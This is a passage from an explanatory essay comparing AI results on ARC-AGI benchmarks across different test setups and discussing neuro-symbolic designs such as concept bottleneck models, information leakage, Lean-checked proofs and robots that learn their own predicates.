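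| July 2026 | GPT-5.6: 92.5% | Claude Opus 5: 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6: 95.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2: 95.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% or 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its reports on each model. The March score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

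The last two rows have two scores for ARC-AGI-3 because the makers tested the models in two ways. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. The other setup uses the provider's own software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports large gaps for models from different companies:

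| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(The second figure for Claude comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't name the setup. An earlier report put its standard score at 79%.)

The proof about shared codes helps to explain the gap. What a player has already tried is part of its situation, so if its notes leave out that a switch does nothing, it may keep pressing the switch. In the standard setup, a model therefore has to work out the rules and judge what it will need to remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an extreme case in which the September model, with reasoning effort set to low, scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in OpenAI's.

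Which score is fairer is debatable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that agents do best when they can remember what they have done. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use but rejects software made specially for the test.

Special software can make an even bigger difference. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This method raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%, though part of the gain came from rerunning games it had done badly on and keeping the better result. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the low score had understated what it could learn about a game, although people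 had supplied the method.

### Concepts that the player makes up

In the provider's setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. About 500 members of the public took part in the human tests. This result conflicts with the old view that a network needs thousands of trials to learn a rule, although the model had far more experience of other things before it started.

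Its notes from the standard setup show how it kept track of the games. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records where the player is, what it is carrying and which way it is facing. Notes from another game record the lengths of several moving parts and the order in which to extend them. ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic models of the games.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, sees this as vindicating a long campaign for symbolic models of the world. The notes are discrete and their parts combine, but like the encodings inside GPT-OSS, they aren't symbolic in Weng's sense, because GPT-6 Astra chose the variables for each game itself. It probably learned the general style of notation from human-written mathematics and code.

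### How much is practice?

Hiding the test puzzles stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. Lake and Baroni's network shows how effective such training can be. According to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), OpenAI trained o3 on the public puzzles from the first ARC-AGI. o3 scored 75.7% on that version's hidden puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, but only 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

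Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that a small Transformer solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 public test after training from random weights for an hour and a half on the puzzles alone. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the test answers. Vakde notes that every concept in the test also appears in the training puzzles. The same method solved 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

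In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 7.78% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. Even if OpenAI's two settings had tripled the second score, it would have been only about 23%. Skill at finding rules in still pictures was evidently not enough for finding them through action.

Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. It could have practised on similar games or become better at exploring and planning in general, and the scores don't show which. As Marcus points out, outsiders know little about how the model works. Practice isn't cheating in itself, since many of the people tested will have played video games before.

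*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more transparent system built on a model with openly available weights. The system writes programs for the puzzles and tests them against the examples, and for the games it records confirmed and rejected rules in files. Without internet access and on limited hardware, it scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in the public rankings of the 2026 competition. Nobody trained its weights on the test games, so it had to work out their rules during play. If the usual competition rules applied, one of the two submissions chosen for final judging in each contest could use weights trained further on the system's own earlier attempts.

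The rise in scores is strong evidence that learned systems can find new rules and combine familiar concepts in new ways, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring hand-written symbols. The scores are weaker evidence about missing concepts, because the makers restrict the puzzles to concepts that nearly everyone has. For example, no ARC-AGI puzzle depends on knowing that glass is solid. ARC Prize also points out that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations.

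### Work that is hard to check

ARC-AGI tasks are also easy to check. A solver can test a proposed rule on the examples before it answers, and in a game it can compare its predictions with what happens next. Suppose a model finds the right rule in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. With ten attempts, its chance of success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, if it can recognise a correct one, but still 30% if it can't. Checking also helps during training, because a program can reward correct answers without a person reading them.

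Much human work has no such check. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own everyday tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, with an average of 65%.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the November results. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 was therefore a poor guide to its performance on this work. Its standard score was perhaps a better guide, since Claude Fable 5.2 also leads on that measure, but two models are too few to establish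 a pattern.

Hong and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate a model's usefulness, partly because many are limited to tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes a similar pattern in Anthropic's own results. Claude Fable 5.2 beats the company's cheaper Opus 5.5 on most tests, but Opus is ahead on two where a judge assesses the finished work.

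The comparison with Epoch's tasks is somewhat unfair to the models, because staff know the organisation's habits and past projects. A score of 82% against a professional standard is still competent, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But the research tasks exposed weaknesses that ARC-AGI puzzles can hardly detect. The models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference would probably judge ten of its own drafts poorly, so extra attempts would help it much less with a research plan than with a puzzle.

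## Systems that combine learned representations with explicit symbols

One method described earlier raised GPT-5.6's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by having the model write each game's rules as a program. The model observed and guessed, and an ordinary computer ran the rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that AI needs hybrids of this kind, which join neural networks to explicit symbols. Many researchers now build them. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that used symbols to explain or constrain neural networks, and about 45% of the studies described hybrids. But researchers test hybrids in such different ways that the results are hard to compare.

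### Marcus against Browning and LeCun

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argue against building symbols into AI systems. They say a network can learn to use symbols from examples, as children learn algebra. They see symbols as cultural inventions that helped people coordinate, so a mind or machine doesn't need to start with them. A hand-made symbol module also works in discrete steps, which gradient descent can't adjust. They think forcing all reasoning through such a module would stop a network from finding solutions its programmers hadn't thought of.

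Marcus replied in the magazine Noema in August 2022 that nobody had ever denied that symbol use might be learned. Marcus argued that how a system came to use symbols is a separate question from whether it uses them, and that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". Marcus still suspected that symbol use, or something that leads to it, is innate. Babies in Marcus's laboratory had extended abstract patterns to new examples, while the best networks of 2022 struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

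The point about multiplication is outdated, since AI now settles conjectures that had been open for decades. But Marcus is right to distinguish the origin of symbols from their use. Marcus would call a network that learned its own symbols a hybrid, and Weng could still call its representation emergent. The brittleness argument depends on who set the concepts, so knowing that a system is a hybrid helps little in judging whether it is brittle. It is more useful to know which part of the system contains the fixed concepts, and whether any other part could reveal that a concept is missing.

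How a system combines its network and symbols also affects its performance. Lappin reports in *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* that building grammatical structure into a language network usually improved its scores by only one or two points. Systems that kept the network and the symbolic program separate, with an interface between them, gave more promising results.

### Learned perception, fixed concepts

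In the simplest hybrid, a network turns an image into named concepts and a symbolic program reasons about them. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, built one that answers questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. Mao told Scientific American (*Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, 2025) that a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. The hybrid needed a tenth as many, and it reached 92% with 7,000.

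*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-step system in which both steps can be learned. One network predicts a list of concepts that people chose, such as "bone spur" in a knee x-ray. A second network uses only those predictions to give the final answer, such as how severe the arthritis is. A radiologist who sees that the "bone spur" is a flaw in the image can correct that value, and the second network then updates its answer. Restricting the second network to the chosen concepts reduced accuracy only slightly. When identifying 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, the best version had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

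If the list is incomplete, however, aliasing returns. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures of cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Several features help determine the type, including whether the feet are flat or pointed. There are ten foot shapes, five flat and five pointed, but the training pictures contained only six of them, and the researchers listed only those six as concepts. When a robot has one of the other four, the correct value of every foot concept is "no", so flat and pointed feet share the same code.

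The researchers corrected every concept the model had got wrong, which left only the effect of the list itself:

| Concept list | Accuracy, familiar feet | Accuracy, unfamiliar feet |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93% | 91% |
| Six foot shapes only | 92% | 77% |

A person can't correct a concept that isn't on the list. An ordinary network scored 88% overall, about two percentage points higher than the corrected model with the incomplete list.

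In this example, the system could have detected the gap. Every robot has feet, so six "no" answers mean that there is a seventh shape, and one extra rule could raise an alarm. Sheet glass wouldn't trigger such an alarm in the delivery robot, because glass fits the concept `flat`.

The same design can be very useful when its list of concepts is complete. Skirzyński and colleagues also had models check computer-generated images of completed sudoku grids, a task that needs only 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The models could pass difficult grids to a person but had to judge the rest with 99% accuracy. The basic concept model judged 80% of the grids itself, and the ordinary network 3%. Sudoku is man-made, so this result fits the exemption Weng and colleagues make for man-made settings.

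Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some software now uses language models in the same way. A developer writes a fixed set of questions, a model answers them, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action. In such a system, a missing concept would be a question the developer did not think to include.

### Leakage

A concept model can sometimes use information beyond its listed concepts, because its concept values are usually probabilities, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Researchers call this leakage.

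In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that the probabilities a network assigns to concepts can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The right answer was always "no", so the right answers could not help tell odd digits from even ones. But a second network did so with 69% accuracy from the two probabilities alone. For instance, a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the first network might give the 9 a 0.05 probability of being a 4 and the 0 a probability of only 0.001. The second network can use that difference even though both values mean "no".

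In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the list named only two of the facts. When those two disagree, as they do half the time, the answer depends on the third. The model's score was how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The two named facts leave both cases undecided a quarter of the time, and the ranking is then a guess, so the best possible score from those facts alone is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The model scored 0.999 because its values for the two named facts also encoded the third, perhaps with 0.95 for one kind of "yes" and 0.85 for another.

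Most researchers treat leakage as a fault, because it makes the named concepts a misleading explanation of the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary, since real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, a strict model identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 extra unnamed values scored 73.3%, and it still responded properly when people corrected its concepts. The design in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) showed no sign of leakage, but the tests used complete concept labels, which make leakage least necessary.

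Three of the designs that Skirzyński and colleagues tested for sorting Glorps from Drents leaked unnamed information, but none beat the ordinary network after perfect corrections. In one, a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could read the foot shape from the internal values with 99% accuracy. A probe trained only on familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The internal values contained information about the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that the rest of the model had not learned to use.

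The bird and robot results are compatible. The bird models were trained on every species, so they could learn unnamed features to replace the missing attributes, but the robot models had no training examples of the four other foot shapes. Leakage can therefore make up for a designer's incomplete list, but it helps much less when the training data has the same gap.

Leaked information can also do harm when conditions change. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added noise to 5% of the pixels in bird photographs. The accuracy of a leaky model fell from 74% to 24%. The researchers noticed that such models become less certain about their named concepts when images are unusual, and used this as a warning. Their own model multiplies the unnamed information for each concept by 1 − H(p), where p is the concept's predicted probability and H(p) measures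 uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The model keeps 92% of the unnamed information at p = 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. On the noisy photographs this raised accuracy only to 30%, though the advantage was larger once people corrected the concepts. The warning also depends on the network detecting that the image is unusual. A clean pane of glass may look exactly like an open path, and the robot would then misclassify it with high confidence.

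Another approach uses a bottleneck with no fixed list of concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the concepts with a written caption, which is the only input to a text classifier. Researchers took flower pictures from the 20 classes the system got wrong most often and added one correct concept to each caption. Accuracy on these pictures rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. A caption can mention almost anything, so the design no longer excludes concepts by leaving them off a list, but the caption still has to mention the details that distinguish one class from another.

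### Proofs for a symbolic checker

In another kind of hybrid, the learned model writes symbols and a separate program checks them. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is the leading example. Every concept in Lean has an exact definition that rests on a few basic rules. The model writes a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows. If a step fails, Lean reports an error and the model can try again.

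On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading the proof at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

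Lean's concepts are as hand-crafted as MYCIN's were, but brittleness does little harm in Lean. Whether a step follows depends only on the definitions and rules, so an omitted fact, like the patient's fluid loss, can't invalidate a proof. The model's bad guesses only waste computing time, unlike the delivery robot's, which can break a window.

An omission can still do damage in the statement itself, because Lean can't judge whether it means what its author intended. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Mathlib, Lean's main library, states it roughly like this:

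If ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

If the author forgot to exclude −2, −4 and the rest, the statement would be false, and people would probably notice the mistake when no proof worked. An extra condition would be more dangerous. If the author accidentally limited the statement to numbers with an imaginary part between −14 and 14, it would be true but almost empty, because the first of the other zeros has an imaginary part of about 14.13. Lean would still accept a proof of it. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but they can leave the computer to check the millions of lines of proof.

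Ordinary problems are harder to translate into formal language than mathematics is. Lappin describes an experiment in which language models turned problems such as finding the shortest route through several towns into code for an exact solver. GPT-4o did much better with the solver than without it, but Llama 3.1 didn't do well even with the solver. Scientific American gives an older example in which GPT-3 translated a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's logical language. The result looked right at first, but it implied that the date was touching the object.

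Even a correct translation can leave something out. A solver can prove that a delivery route is the shortest for the distances it receives, but if the code has no variable for closed streets, the route it chooses may run through one. The solver cannot detect this. The language model might, if it is given a traffic report or a driver's message, and it can then add the variable itself, whereas in an expert system a programmer had to add it.

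### Robots that choose their own predicates

People chose the concepts for the bird and x-ray models, and mathematicians defined those in Lean. Mao, quoted in Scientific American, hopes for systems that "invent their own symbolic representation". Roboticists have begun to build such systems using predicates, which are statements that are true or false of the objects in a scene. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) cites two examples.

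In 2023, Tom Silver's group generated candidate predicates automatically from measurements such as an object's height or how far a gripper is open. "Height is at most 0.37" could be one, even though no language has a word for it. The following year, Ashay Athalye's group had a model trained on pictures and text propose the candidates instead. Their method has four steps:

1. People give the robot a set of basic skills and a few short demonstrations, recorded as images.
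2. The model suggests many predicates that might matter and judges from the images when each one is true.
3. An algorithm keeps a small set that is useful for planning, and uses it to learn what each skill requires and changes.
4. Given a new goal, the model describes the scene with these predicates, and an ordinary planning program searches for a sequence of skills that reaches the goal.

Suppose the delivery robot has an arm and has seen several demonstrations of opening a gate. If `HandEmpty` was true before every demonstration, the robot can learn it as a requirement, and if `GateOpen` changed from false to true each time, it can learn that change as the effect. Good predicates also greatly reduce the search for a plan. With five skills and a plan of six steps, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences. If the learned requirements rule out all but two skills at each step, only 2⁶ = 64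 remain.

Athalye's group found that the method worked in simulation and on real robots with new kinds and numbers of objects, new backgrounds, and tasks much longer than the demonstrations. But the robot selected its predicates more than it invented them, because the model that proposed them had learned from human words and pictures. Silver's predicates depend less on language, but people chose the measurements.

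This system can miss a distinction in two ways. The model may never propose a predicate for it, or the algorithm may discard the predicate. If the demonstrations contained no glass, `GlassAhead` was always false and did not improve the plans, so the algorithm has no basis for keeping it. Ordinary networks have the same weakness when a difference never matters in training.

However, an explicit plan makes the gap easier to notice. The plan predicts that `AtCustomer` will be true after the robot drives forward. If the robot is still at the bus shelter, the prediction has failed at a particular step. A robot with hand-written predicates could detect this too, but a programmer would have to add the missing predicate. The robot that selects its own predicates could add the failed trip to its examples and run the selection again. `GlassAhead` would now explain why driving forward usually works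 but failed here, although the robot would have learned this only after breaking the shelter's glass panel.

### When a language model calls a tool

Many language models now write and run code while they answer a question. Belle and Marcus count this as neuro-symbolic AI, and argue that people who overlook the tools give the neural network too much credit. In a footnote, they concede it's debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver.

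*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay, takes the opposite view. It treats symbol systems as useful tools but "not the intelligence itself", just as a mathematician who uses algebra software still does the thinking. Its main evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, a DeepMind system that reasoned in Lean reached the silver-medal standard on problems that people had translated for it. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. This is good evidence that a model can find proofs without working in formal symbols, but it doesn't show that checking is unimportant, especially for a proof that is 17 million lines long.

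Browning and LeCun's essay can support either answer to whether a network that writes programs for a Python interpreter is a hybrid. They define a hybrid as a model with a symbolic part that gradient descent can't adjust, and the interpreter fits that description if it counts as part of the model. But they also write that deep learning aims for symbol use to emerge in a system's behaviour, without symbols inside the machine, and a network that has learned when to write a program is a fair example of that too.

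Weng's rule that one hand-crafted boundary makes a representation symbolic leads to the same difficulty, because the answer depends on whether the interpreter counts as part of the system or as an outside tool, like a pocket calculator. The answer makes little difference to brittleness. Python's own concepts, such as whole numbers and lists, are hand-crafted but complete for their purpose, so they are seldom the problem. The risk comes from the variables the model chooses for each task. If it writes a program that calculates the delivery robot's stopping distance using speed but not ice, Python will do the arithmetic correctly, but the calculated distance will be too short on an icy surface and the robot will slide into the road.
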